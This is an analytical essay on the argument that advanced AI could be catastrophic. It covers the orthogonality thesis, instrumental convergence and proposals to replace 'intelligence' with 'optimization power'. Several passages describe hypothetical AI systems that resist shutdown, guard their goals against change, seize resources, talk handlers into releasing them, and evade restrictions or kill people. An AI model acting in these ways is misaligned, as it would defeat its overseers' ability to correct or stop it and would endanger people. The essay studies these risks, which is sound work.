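# Optimization power and capability in place of "intelligence" in the argument for AI risk

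## The risk argument and the trouble with the word "intelligence"

The argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for humanity goes roughly like this. People may build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and they could not keep control if those machines opposed them. A machine can also be very intelligent and still pursue goals that leave no room for human beings. Versions of this reasoning go back to the 1950s, and "intelligence" has usually been its central term. Many who defend it now prefer to speak of a system's optimization power (roughly, how far it can push the world toward a given result), its capability or its competence. This change of vocabulary, which this report calls the substitution, is meant to block the objection that a truly intelligent machine would have good goals.

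According to Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage "take control". The statistician I. J. Good described how machines could come to outstrip us in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that could far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us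 how to keep it under control".

The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) quotes Good's passage without that proviso, while Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) quotes the passage in full. The proviso matters because it is the only part of the passage that concerns what the machine would be trying to do. The definition covers only performance, so a machine could meet it without being docile.

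Chalmers recast Good's reasoning as numbered premises. He writes AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI+ leads to AI++ if gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, and if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Chalmers acknowledges that this assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. To keep consciousness out of the argument, he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so a system with superintelligent outputs counts as superintelligent whatever happens inside it.

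The usual word is now superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines it as any intellect that is far better than the ablest people at nearly everything, from creative work in science to social skills and "general wisdom". This definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which is good at only one thing, and the scientific community, which is not integrated enough to count as a single intellect. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by Müller and Cannon, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This wording no longer mentions wisdom, though a reader may well count moral judgement as a domain of interest.

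People might be unable to control such a system. Bostrom reasoned in 2003 that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, because of its superior planning and the technologies it could develop. It could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. Even on an isolated computer that could communicate only by text, it might talk its handlers into releasing it.

### Final goals and the paperclip maximizer

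To show that a superintelligence would do harm, the argument also needs an account of goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For a person saving money to travel, saving is an instrumental goal, and they will drop it if somebody offers them a free ticket.

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains an example that is still used in discussions of AI risk. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, and the machine's top goal ends up being to make paperclips. It then turns the whole Earth, and growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Writers on AI risk call this machine the paperclip maximizer. The paperclips stand for any final goal that is harmless in small amounts but worthless to people if pursuing it uses up everything else.

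The example presupposes that a system can be highly intelligent and have a trivial goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal is possible, in principle, for a system at almost any level of intelligence. A thought experiment in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, makes the claim easier to believe. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many. They would still do science, eat lunch and plan ahead, since all of that helps. If someone who is paid to do so can work out which course of action yields the most paperclips, there should be a possible agent that works it out without being paid.

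The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex goals, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He called such constraints "weak" in 2012, but *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post, points out that the matching passage of his 2014 book omits the word. The post argues that the exceptions, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis because they rule out indefinitely many combinations of intelligence and goals. That may be right if the thesis is about every combination, but the risk argument depends only on combinations of high intelligence with a simple goal that is indifferent to people, and neither exception rules those out.

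A more serious limitation is that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. Arbital explicitly limits it to the claim that at least one suitable design exists, which leaves open what researchers would want to build. Bostrom also denies that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one likes. The thesis therefore implies that a paperclip maximizer is possible, but not that one is likely. Bostrom partly fills this gap with a separate judgement, offered without proof, that a machine that values only the decimals of pi is probably technically easier to build than one that values human welfare.

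A machine with a bad goal would go so far because of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. All of these would help the paperclip maximizer. For example, it makes fewer paperclips if somebody switches it off, and more if it controls more steel, energy and computing hardware. It could harm people without hating them, because they might interfere with production and are made of matter it could use. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might be threats and are certainly "physical resources".

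Keeping one's goals is the least intuitive item in this list. Arbital gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees the murders and judges them by his current values. A paperclip maximizer considering kinder goals would likewise foresee fewer paperclips and count that against the change. A superintelligence with a good goal would keep it for the same reason, which is why Bostrom in 2003 put so much weight on the goals a superintelligence starts with.

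A machine with a limited goal may still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom describes an agent that aims to make just 32 paperclips and always takes the action with the highest expected value. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

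Instrumental convergence is a claim about tendencies, and its strength varies with the circumstances. Bostrom concedes that an agent without an easy way to gather resources may not find expansion worthwhile, and that rivals of similar power complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. He also lists cases in which an agent would change its own final goals, for instance to make its side of a bargain credible. Steve Omohundro, whose earlier work Bostrom credits, made a starker claim in 2008: "without special precautions" an advanced AI will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a critical essay, quotes this as a conviction that every AI turns into a psychopath however well its makers design it, but that reading ignores the qualifier "without special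 precautions".

### The objection that such a machine would not be intelligent

Many people who first hear of the paperclip maximizer respond that it sounds remarkably stupid. The best-known version of this response comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes that the story requires an AI brilliant enough to turn one chemical element into another and re-engineer human brains, yet "so imbecilic" that it causes a disaster by misunderstanding something simple. Pinker sees choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals as part of intelligence, not an add-on that engineers might forget to install. In a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he concludes that a system that pursued one goal while oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid".

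Part of this misses the example, because in Bostrom's story the programmers make the blunder and the machine misunderstands nothing. It may know that they wanted something else, but that knowledge has no influence on a system whose final goal is paperclips. Pinker supplies the premise for this answer elsewhere in his essay, where he defines intelligence as the ability to find novel means to a goal and insists that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". If intelligence doesn't include goals, a machine could be superb at finding means and still have a single absurd goal. Pinker also objects that no technologically sophisticated society would build such a system and give it power. That is a prediction about engineers and institutions, and its truth doesn't depend on what "intelligence" means.

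Müller and Cannon make a stronger version of the objection, which does not depend on the machine making a mistake. Humans reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, and act on the revised goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see the project as pointless. If superintelligence means greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, they ask, what would stop a superintelligence from doing what ordinary people manage? A forum post, *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, argues from the concept of intelligence itself that highly intelligent thinking includes self-doubt and ethical thinking, and so will very probably have ethical goals.

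Bostrom's early definition gives this line of thought some support. If superintelligence includes general wisdom, a machine that turns its makers into paperclips seems a poor example of it. Bostrom even writes in the 2003 paper that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". Yet he gives the paperclip example a few pages later. The claim and the example are consistent only if a machine can excel at moral reasoning, as it might excel at the history of chess, without being motivated by its conclusions.

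By 2012 Bostrom had narrowed the word "intelligence". In his paper on orthogonality, it means something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. We can call this instrumental intelligence. He illustrates it with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly around it and so be highly intelligent in the narrow sense. Bostrom treats moral knowledge in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system could have perfect instrumental rationality and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

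Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality" because some philosophers give "rationality" a thicker, normative meaning. But for many readers, "intelligence" also means more than he intended. In the same paper, he describes a mind too alien to have beliefs or desires and calls it, "more neutrally", an "optimization process". Later writers dropped "intelligence" altogether and used terms like this instead.

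The narrower definition answers the objection that a paperclip maximizer is not truly intelligent, because that objection concerns the word and not what the machine does. But a stipulated meaning is hard to keep consistent over a long argument, especially when the same word also describes a machine that outperforms people at everything. A column in Quanta Magazine treats the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals as one of the beliefs a person must already hold to reach the catastrophic conclusion, along with the beliefs that humans could insert any goal into a superintelligent agent and that the agent would do anything to achieve it. Müller and Cannon go further and argue that the argument relies on two different senses of "intelligence".

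### The schematic argument

One way to find out whether a different word helps is to write the argument with a blank, X, where "intelligence" stood:

1. People can build systems with far more X than humans have.
2. If such systems opposed us, we could not control them.
3. Any amount of X can go with almost any final goal.
4. For most final goals, high X brings the pursuit of resources and control.

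Therefore, building systems with far more X than humans have risks catastrophe.

This report reconstructs the argument in its own words; Good, Chalmers and Bostrom do not state it in these terms. The claim that such systems are within reach comes from Good and Chalmers, the claim about control from Good's proviso and Bostrom's 2003 paper, and the two claims about goals from Bostrom's 2012 paper. The conclusion is stated as a risk because "most final goals" refers to a space of possible goals, and engineers do not draw from that space at random. No choice of X settles how likely they are to end up with a dangerous goal.

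The same X must make every premise true. Otherwise the argument equivocates, as does the argument that feathers are light, so a feather cannot be dark. Suppose X is skill at chess. People have built systems with far more of it than any human has, and it has no evident bearing on what else a system might aim at. But the second premise fails, because nobody would struggle to control a chess program. If X is instead wisdom in the full sense, which includes caring about the right things, a vastly wise opponent might well be beyond human control. But the third premise then fails, because wisdom of that kind rules out many final goals.

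A candidate for X can also make a premise true by definition. If X is the power to defeat all human opposition, for example, the premise about control becomes trivial, and the whole dispute moves to whether anyone can build a system with that power.

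## Restating the argument without the word

A reader who counts good sense as part of intelligence will reject the premise that any amount of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Many writers on AI risk would rather drop the word "intelligence" and see whether the argument works without it than debate the word's meaning.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) kept the term "Artificial Intelligence" but told readers, under the heading "Misleading terminology alert", that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, an entry by Zack_M_Davis, Grognor and greenrd in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, explains that "artificial intelligence" can suggest something humanlike, yet a device with no feelings and nothing human about it could still change the future drastically and in precise ways.

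A writer replacing the word "intelligence" first identifies the connotation that misleads people, then chooses a property that depends only on a system's effects and rewrites the premises in terms of it. If the original objection no longer applies to the rewritten argument, it was an objection to the word.

### From "intelligence" to "optimization power"

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) starts from psychological studies of what ordinary people mean by intelligence. People expect an intelligent person to be creative, self-confident, socially competent and careful, and they don't expect dishonesty, apathy or unreliability. The details vary between cultures (Chinese people tend to include modesty and perseverance, for example), but the associations are overwhelmingly favourable. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute this partly to the affect heuristic, a bias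 that leads people to draw conclusions about a thing from their feelings about it. Someone who feels warmly about intelligence will tend to assume that a more intelligent being is also better in other ways.

Intelligence might really go with good character, even if we can explain why people would believe so anyway. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out more moral than people, partly because criminality in humans falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might account for the correlation. Perhaps people who do well at school have more to lose from a conviction, in which case the correlation would not be evidence about machines.

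They propose replacing "intelligence" with "optimal goal fulfillment in a wide variety of environments", an idea they take from the AI researcher Shane Legg and call optimization power. They consider Legg's formal measure only a first step because it scores a system by its performance on tasks that give a reward, and they want a notion that also covers goals about the world, such as the number of paperclips in it. They write "machine superoptimizer" where others write "machine superintelligence".

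The new term doesn't suggest that the machine will be honest, feel at some point that it has made enough paperclips, or be moved by moral argument. The machine need not even be conscious. But the term doesn't suggest the opposite either. A superoptimizer whose final goal was to deal honestly with people would be extremely good at it. Changing the word removes a reason to be confident that the machine will behave well, but any reason for alarm has to come from the argument's other premises.

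Muehlhauser and Helm also consider superoptimizers with goals that sound moral. If a superoptimizer's final goal were to minimize human suffering, they think it would find a way to kill everyone painlessly, since without people there is no human suffering. The word "superoptimizer" makes it easier to remember that a machine could know nobody meant this and do it anyway.

Muehlhauser and Helm compare such a machine to a genie with two traits, superpower and literalness. It can reshape the world, and it carries out a precise instruction with no regard for common sense. Optimization power accounts only for the superpower. The machine would behave literally only if its makers had given it a goal that left out much of what people care about, so Muehlhauser and Helm need a separate argument that human values are too complex to specify easily. This argument takes up most of their paper.

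In a draft of *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis to counter the instinctive thought that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality. He thinks "intelligence" has too many connotations and "efficiency" would be a better word, but he keeps the established vocabulary and asks readers to treat "superintelligence" as a synonym for "superefficient algorithm". He is concerned with whether the system can achieve its goals in general situations, however it works inside.

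Armstrong then uses both vocabularies to state the claim that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. He writes that "All human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible, while "All human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" seems ridiculous. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

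The comparison is less fair than it looks, because Armstrong replaces both "rational beings" with "superefficient algorithms" and "follow the same morality" with "accomplish the same task". A baker and a surveyor can share a morality while doing different tasks. If we change only the first phrase, we get "All human-designed superefficient algorithms would follow the same morality", which sounds unsupported but not absurd. The word "algorithm" also makes people think of something mindless. Still, the comparison shows that the claim about rational beings gets much of its appeal from the words "rational" and "being". Armstrong argues separately about whether the claim is true.

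### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky returned to the problem of definition with Nate Soares in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They keep the word "intelligence" but define it by what it does. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare the word to "engine". A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common internally, but both are engines because they turn other kinds of energy into motion. Similarly, anything that does the work of intelligence is intelligent. They divide this work into predicting what will happen and steering events toward some outcome.

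One important difference between the two kinds of work is that a prediction can be checked against what happens and scored in a standard way. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain is 80% likely. If the score is simply the probability they gave to whatever happened, they do best by claiming certainty, which scores 0.8 on average, while an honest 80% scores only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, the average is 0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log (1 − *p*), where *p* is the stated chance of rain, and this is highest when *p* is 0.8, the forecaster's honest estimate. Since all forecasters face the same world, good forecasters with the same information tend to agree more as they improve.

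Agents that steer well can still aim for different outcomes, because steering has what Yudkowsky and Soares call a free parameter, the destination. Generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. To judge how well someone has ordered a pizza, you need to know which toppings they like. The definition therefore leaves goals open, as "superoptimizer" does, and it also gives a reason for doing so.

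Steering matters for the risk argument because when two parties want incompatible outcomes, the one that is better at finding actions that work despite the other's responses will tend to get its way. For example, when a human plays the chess program Stockfish, the game moves toward positions in which the human is checkmated, whatever the human tries. The human may be right that Stockfish isn't really intelligent, but that doesn't change the result of the game.

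Yudkowsky and Soares add the exception that the human could turn Stockfish off. Stockfish steers the chessboard better than anyone alive, but it has no influence on the power supply. So the better steerer wins only if its skill covers what the parties are fighting over. Even then, a large enough head start can make up for the other side's lack of skill, as when a strong player starts the game without a queen. The parties must also want incompatible outcomes, because someone who wants what a far better steerer is already bringing about has no reason to fear it.

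Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review of the book, makes two complaints about the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that very good prediction requires some steering, since a scientist trying to predict the physical world has to plan experiments and change course when, say, the magnets are too weak. The reviewer answers that a weather model would be more accurate if it could run experiments, but that wouldn't let it control the weather. That is right, and it limits what one can infer from a system's skill at prediction, but it doesn't make steering less important.

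The reviewer also points out that markets both predict and steer, so they would count as intelligent too. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept at least part of this, because the stock market is their own example of something that predicts well without resembling a brain. Any definition based on effects will include some unexpected things. This isn't a problem for the risk argument, which concerns only systems that steer far better than humanity does, rather than everything intelligent. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whatever philosophers decide about the word, something real has put the fate of the planet in the hands of humans rather than chimpanzees.

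### An argument about extreme optimization

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out an argument for extinction in which no premise mentions intelligence as a quality of the machine. They start from Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their extreme version is the hypothesis that almost any goal people might specify would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether it is true. The argument they examine for it runs as follows:

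1. Any attempt to specify human values completely will be imperfect, because it is hard to define concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" in terms of fundamental physics.
2. An agent with a wrongly specified goal has an incentive to disrupt its environment, since it can take apart almost anything for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would probably also resist milder disruption, which could give the agent a reason to kill them first.
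4. Restrictions on what the agent can do will fail by default if it is powerful enough. It might act through people or institutions, build tools or copies of itself, dismantle the restrictions, or do something that nobody foresaw.

This argument also changes a premise of the schematic argument. Instead of assuming that any amount of X can go with almost any final goal, Kovarik and colleagues need to assume only that people can't write down exactly what they want. That premise is about human limitations, so it would hold whatever the machine was like. A critic who thinks that great ability brings good goals can still object, but it wouldn't be enough to say that a paperclip maximizer would be stupid. The critic would have to argue that the agent will abandon the goal its makers gave it for the one they intended.

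Kovarik and colleagues assume agents "capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation" and do not ask whether anyone could build them. That assumption makes the premise about restrictions much easier to accept, because an agent without limits could get around almost anything. They call their hypothesis the weak version because it covers only what happens at the extreme. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause a disaster and how that amount depends on the goal. Without such an estimate, the argument is compatible with the view that every system people ever build will fall safely short of the extreme.

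Kovarik and colleagues also ask what a formal model would need in order to test the argument. A model in which the agent chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm" would be useless, because its builder has already decided what counts as harm. A useful model would have to let the agent take apart virtually any part of its surroundings and include outcomes that stand for human extinction. Such a model would be so complex that formal analysis might be extremely difficult, so the argument can be hard to check even after a careful restatement has made it clear. They conclude that current scientific methods might miss the danger whether or not it is real.

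### The objection about the word and the objection about power

People who reject the paperclip maximizer often say that it would not be truly intelligent. They may mean that the word "intelligent" shouldn't apply to it, or that a machine with such a goal could never become so powerful. Arbital separates these two claims in a discussion of the belief that any mind that knows what is right must be motivated by it.

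Someone with this belief could refuse to call the maximizer intelligent even while it builds Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that enclose a star to capture its energy. They could also deny that it truly understands goodness, even if it predicts with great accuracy what people will say about goodness. Neither position implies that the machine will fail at anything. Arbital replies that if an agent can build Dyson spheres, it doesn't matter for practical purposes whether we define it as intelligent, because a definition that excludes paperclip maximizers doesn't make them less powerful. Bostrom made a similar point in 2012, when he warned that questions about whether a system is rational or justified should not blind us to systems that fail such tests but are "nevertheless very powerful". The substitution fully answers this form of the objection, because one can grant that the machine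 is not intelligent without changing any premise about optimization power.

A different critic might hold that the maximizer's mind must be defective in a way that deprives it of some ability. Arbital treats this as a claim about what machines can do. Changing the vocabulary doesn't answer this objection, because it can be restated as the claim that nothing could have enough optimization power to defeat humanity without also examining its final goals. Müller and Cannon make a case of this kind, starting from the way people reflect on their goals. To tell the two objections apart, one can ask the critic what the machine would be unable to do, and if the answer is "nothing", the disagreement is about a word.

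Defenders of the risk argument have to answer the claim about power with arguments about minds, and one of several concerns curiosity. The objection is that a machine that cared only about paperclips would take no interest in electromagnetism and would fall behind more curious rivals. Arbital answers that the machine could do science because science leads to more paperclips. A critic who sees that curiosity would help has found a better plan for making paperclips, and a sufficiently capable machine would find the same plan.

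In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about reflection with a variant of the paid paperclip maker. Someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family doesn't reflect that cubes are boring and give up. They argue that a mind wouldn't do so either if the same calculations about cubes directly controlled its actions.

The cube seller shows that thinking well about cubes doesn't require a good attitude to cubes. The example is weaker evidence about the second mind, because the seller has other motives, such as love of family, and somebody might argue that a mind develops wide abilities only together with such motives. Arbital allows for this possibility, because it presents its strong form of the orthogonality thesis as the empirical claim that an agent with a given goal faces no difficulty beyond finding out how to achieve it. If it turned out to be especially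 hard for a machine to keep pursuing paperclips as it changed itself, that would count against the thesis.

Armstrong tries to show how much a critic would have to believe. *General purpose intelligence* begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and says it would work with any goal. Arbital is more cautious, because at least one version of AIXI can pursue only goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and could not easily be adapted to pursue goals about diamonds in the outside world. Arbital still holds that, for any given goal, one can write a formula for some other agent with unlimited computing power that pursues it. But the simplest such agents cannot modify themselves, so they leave open whether agents capable of self-reflection could also pursue any goal.

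Armstrong moves from unlimited agents to ones that could exist by imagining an agent with enormous resources that designs a smaller machine to pursue its goal in our world. Anyone who thinks that no efficient machine could have that goal must say that this designer would fail. They must also say that a human society would fail to build such a machine even if it were highly motivated, had huge resources and worked on the problem for a million years. These consequences sound far-fetched, and they put pressure on the critic to explain what would go wrong. Armstrong acknowledges that they all follow from the single claim that no such machine can exist, so a critic with a good reason for that claim could accept the consequences too.

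Armstrong's argument about designers is harder to avoid. Designers want their machine to keep the goal they gave it, and if they suspected that superintelligences drift toward some common morality, they would work to prevent the drift. A critic who predicts convergence has to believe it would happen even when people were deliberately trying to stop it. Armstrong also asks why designers who fail to give a machine the goal they intended should all err in the same direction. Accidents and faulty work would more naturally produce a wide range of goals. These arguments considerably weaken the claim that good goals are inevitable. They give less support to the claim that bad goals are likely, because many designers will be aiming for good ones.

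### Whether the new phrase assumes the danger

Some critics think that the phrase "really powerful optimization process" has the frightening conclusion built into it. They take it to describe something that pushes its surroundings toward a result fixed from the start, and few of the things we call intelligent do that. People's aims change over their lives. A program that designs aircraft wings may try a huge number of shapes, but it does so in a simulator and doesn't change any real wing. To improve real wings itself, it would need a model of the world and a way to tell which things in the world are wings. The critics say that calling AI a "really powerful optimization process" assumes this difficult step while appearing to be a neutral description.

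They add that a more capable system does not always have larger visible effects. Suppose two systems have the same goals, and one of those goals is to leave the world as it would have been without them. The more capable system may change its surroundings less, because it finds solutions that satisfy this goal along with the others. An observer who judged capability only by the amount of change would then rank the less capable system higher.

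The obvious reply is that naming a thing doesn't assert that it exists. We can define "unicorn" without believing in unicorns, and we can talk about powerful optimization processes without claiming that anyone will build one. "Optimizer" also covers many harmless things, including the wing program. And "intelligence" is hardly neutral, since it leads many people to assume that the machine will be like a human being. If we measure optimization power by how well a system satisfies its own preferences, the system that tries to change little would get credit for leaving the world undisturbed.

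The reply is logically correct, but the critics have noticed a real risk in how people use the phrase. If I agree to call future AI systems "really powerful optimization processes", I have agreed that they will be powerful and will optimize something before anyone has given me a reason to think so. The same applies to Muehlhauser and Helm's definition, which describes a machine that has goals and can achieve them in a wide variety of environments. Researchers might build very useful systems that lack one or both of these features. The fair way to use the new vocabulary is in the conditional claim that if people build such a machine, its power won't make it kind. The premise that people can build one then needs its own evidence.

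### From what is possible to what is likely

The word "orthogonal" can mislead as well. Bostrom pictured ability and goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. His thesis concerns only what is possible, so nearly all actual agents could still lie in one corner of the graph. But in statistics "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated", and readers who bring that meaning will think the thesis is that a system's ability is no evidence of its goals. Disaster then seems almost certain, since only a small share of all possible goals would leave room for human beings. Replacing "intelligence" with "optimization power" doesn't prevent this mistake, because the mistake is about how ability relates to goals.

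The main defenders of the thesis disclaim the stronger reading. Armstrong's draft restricts the thesis to "possible states" and does not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it does not address how hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal. Arbital uses it to support the modest claims that people could build a nice AI and that, if they tried and failed, the AI would not automatically decide to be nice. Those claims are enough to answer someone who thinks that ability guarantees good goals.

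Some of the supporting arguments do encourage readers to move from "possible" to "likely". Arbital describes a space of minds a million bits wide, which contains 2^1,000,000 possible minds. The claim that some mind has a given property therefore has that many chances to be true. Arbital admits that this argument is very generic and would work for any property. It gives some support to the claim that such a mind could exist, but it would give almost none to a claim about which machines companies will build, because companies choose designs for particular purposes and most would strongly prefer not to kill their customers.

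There are also reasons to doubt that ability and goals will be cleanly separate in practice. *orthogonality is expensive*, a forum summary of a post by Beren, describes a trade-off between general and specialized designs. A system that could serve any goal equally well would take too many resources to be practical, so the systems people build will fall somewhere short of full orthogonality. It is therefore a mistake to picture future AI as a goal-neutral system that someone gives a goal at the end. This is only limited reassurance, because if a system's goals are tangled up with its abilities, its makers can't simply add a good goal either, and the goals it has may still be bad.

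Yudkowsky and Soares do think that bad goals are likely, for separate reasons. When a system predicts badly, more data and computing power may correct the error, because its predictions can be checked against what happens. They know of no comparable score for whether a system is pursuing the goals people want, at least none that is simple and that a system couldn't game. Training that makes a system more capable will therefore not automatically improve its goals. They also claim that gradient descent, the usual method of training AI by many small adjustments, most easily produces preferences that are "complex, weird, and unintended", and they say explicitly that this claim is not part of the orthogonality thesis.

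The point about scoring shows more than that bad goals are possible, since it rules out one way they might correct themselves. But we can't infer from it how often developers will fail when they work on the problem directly. A Lawfare review of the book lists the difficulty of this work, which researchers call alignment, among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle. The reviewer also asks whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

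## Optimization power and how it is measured

The risk argument can rest on optimization power only if we can tell when one system has more of it than another. Later writers usually start from the measure Yudkowsky (2008) proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He thinks of optimization as hitting a small target. A process that optimizes well brings about outcomes that rank high in its own preferences and would rarely occur without it. The rarer such outcomes are, the more optimization power it took to reach one.

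To calculate a score, we need a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a measure over the outcomes, which gives each of them a weight. If the number of outcomes is finite, the measure can be a simple count. We find every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one the process reached, add up the weights, and divide by the total weight of all outcomes. The result is the chance of doing at least this well by picking an outcome at random. These chances are often astronomically small, so Yudkowsky takes a logarithm:

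optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Optimization power is measured in bits, and each additional bit means a process can hit a target half the size. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* gives the example of a process with 20 bits of power, which can hit a target of about one in a million.

### An example with 1,024 outcomes

Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted possible outcomes and a process reaches the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least that good, so the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the score is 8 bits. The worst outcome would score 0 bits and the best would score 10, so no process can score more than 10 bits here, however capable it is.

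Equal weights may give a poor picture of what would have happened without the process. For example, the four best outcomes might tend to occur on their own, with a combined probability of 1/16. Using these probabilities as the baseline halves the score for the same achievement, from 8 bits to 4, even though the process's behavior and preferences haven't changed.

Suppose a rock rolls down a hill and stops in one of 1,024 equally likely places. Someone who sees where it stops and then declares that the rock preferred that place to all others can credit it with 10 bits of optimization power. The same trick works for anything. The number is therefore meaningful only relative to a baseline, and only if we don't derive the preference ordering from the outcome we are scoring.

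In a comment on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that unless we restrict which preferences a system might have, we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences. A participant in a later discussion added that if we credit each system with whatever goal gives it the highest score, we will conclude that everything has the goal of obeying the laws of physics and achieves it perfectly.

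Yudkowsky's answer is that we should attribute preferences to a system only if doing so helps us predict what it will do. A message describing everything a system will do gets longer if we add a statement of what the system wants and how powerful it is. The statement is worth adding only if it lets us shorten the rest of the message by more than its own length. If we know that the chess computer Deep Blue wants to win, we can predict that it will win even if we can't predict its moves. But saying that a rock wanted to lie exactly where it does only repeats where it lies. Similarly, "the coin wants to land heads" predicts no more than "the coin always lands heads".

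A high score can also mislead as evidence that an optimizer is present. One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked what would follow if we knew that any optimizer in the area would exert at least 100 bits. An outcome worth 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 trials. The evidence depends on how probable the outcome is with an optimizer compared with how probable it is without one, and the score reflects only the second probability.

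### What would have happened otherwise

People judge machines against an informal human baseline. Yudkowsky observes that a solution we find without effort doesn't seem improbable to us, even if a chimpanzee would never find it, so we are impressed only by less obvious solutions. He thinks this is one reason people say there has been no progress in AI. They compare a program with a dim human, whereas his measure uses random noise as the baseline.

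mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of proposed measures, makes the baseline explicit. It is a default probability distribution, which represents what we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action. The score is then −log₂ of the default probability of doing at least as well as the agent did.

It is often unclear how to construct this distribution. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport. You would be very unlikely to arrive if the friend turned at random at every junction, but you expect to arrive because you know the friend wants to get you there. To construct the baseline, you have to set aside the friend's purpose and keep everything else you know, and there is no obvious general method for doing that. For an AI system, the baseline could be that its computers stand idle, that people do the work by hand, or that a rival company's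 system does it. The same result could score many bits against idle computers and almost none against the rival system.

In the discussion of mattmacdermott's review, one reader imagined two buttons. Pressing one brings about the best world you can conceive of, and pressing the other gets you a taco. If all possible worlds have equal weight, pressing the first button shows far more optimization power, though both are equally easy to press. We could give the ideal world a high default probability because it was only one press away, but the reader objected that choosing the default distribution then becomes the entire problem. We would have to build into it everything that makes some results easy and others hard, which is what we hoped to measure.

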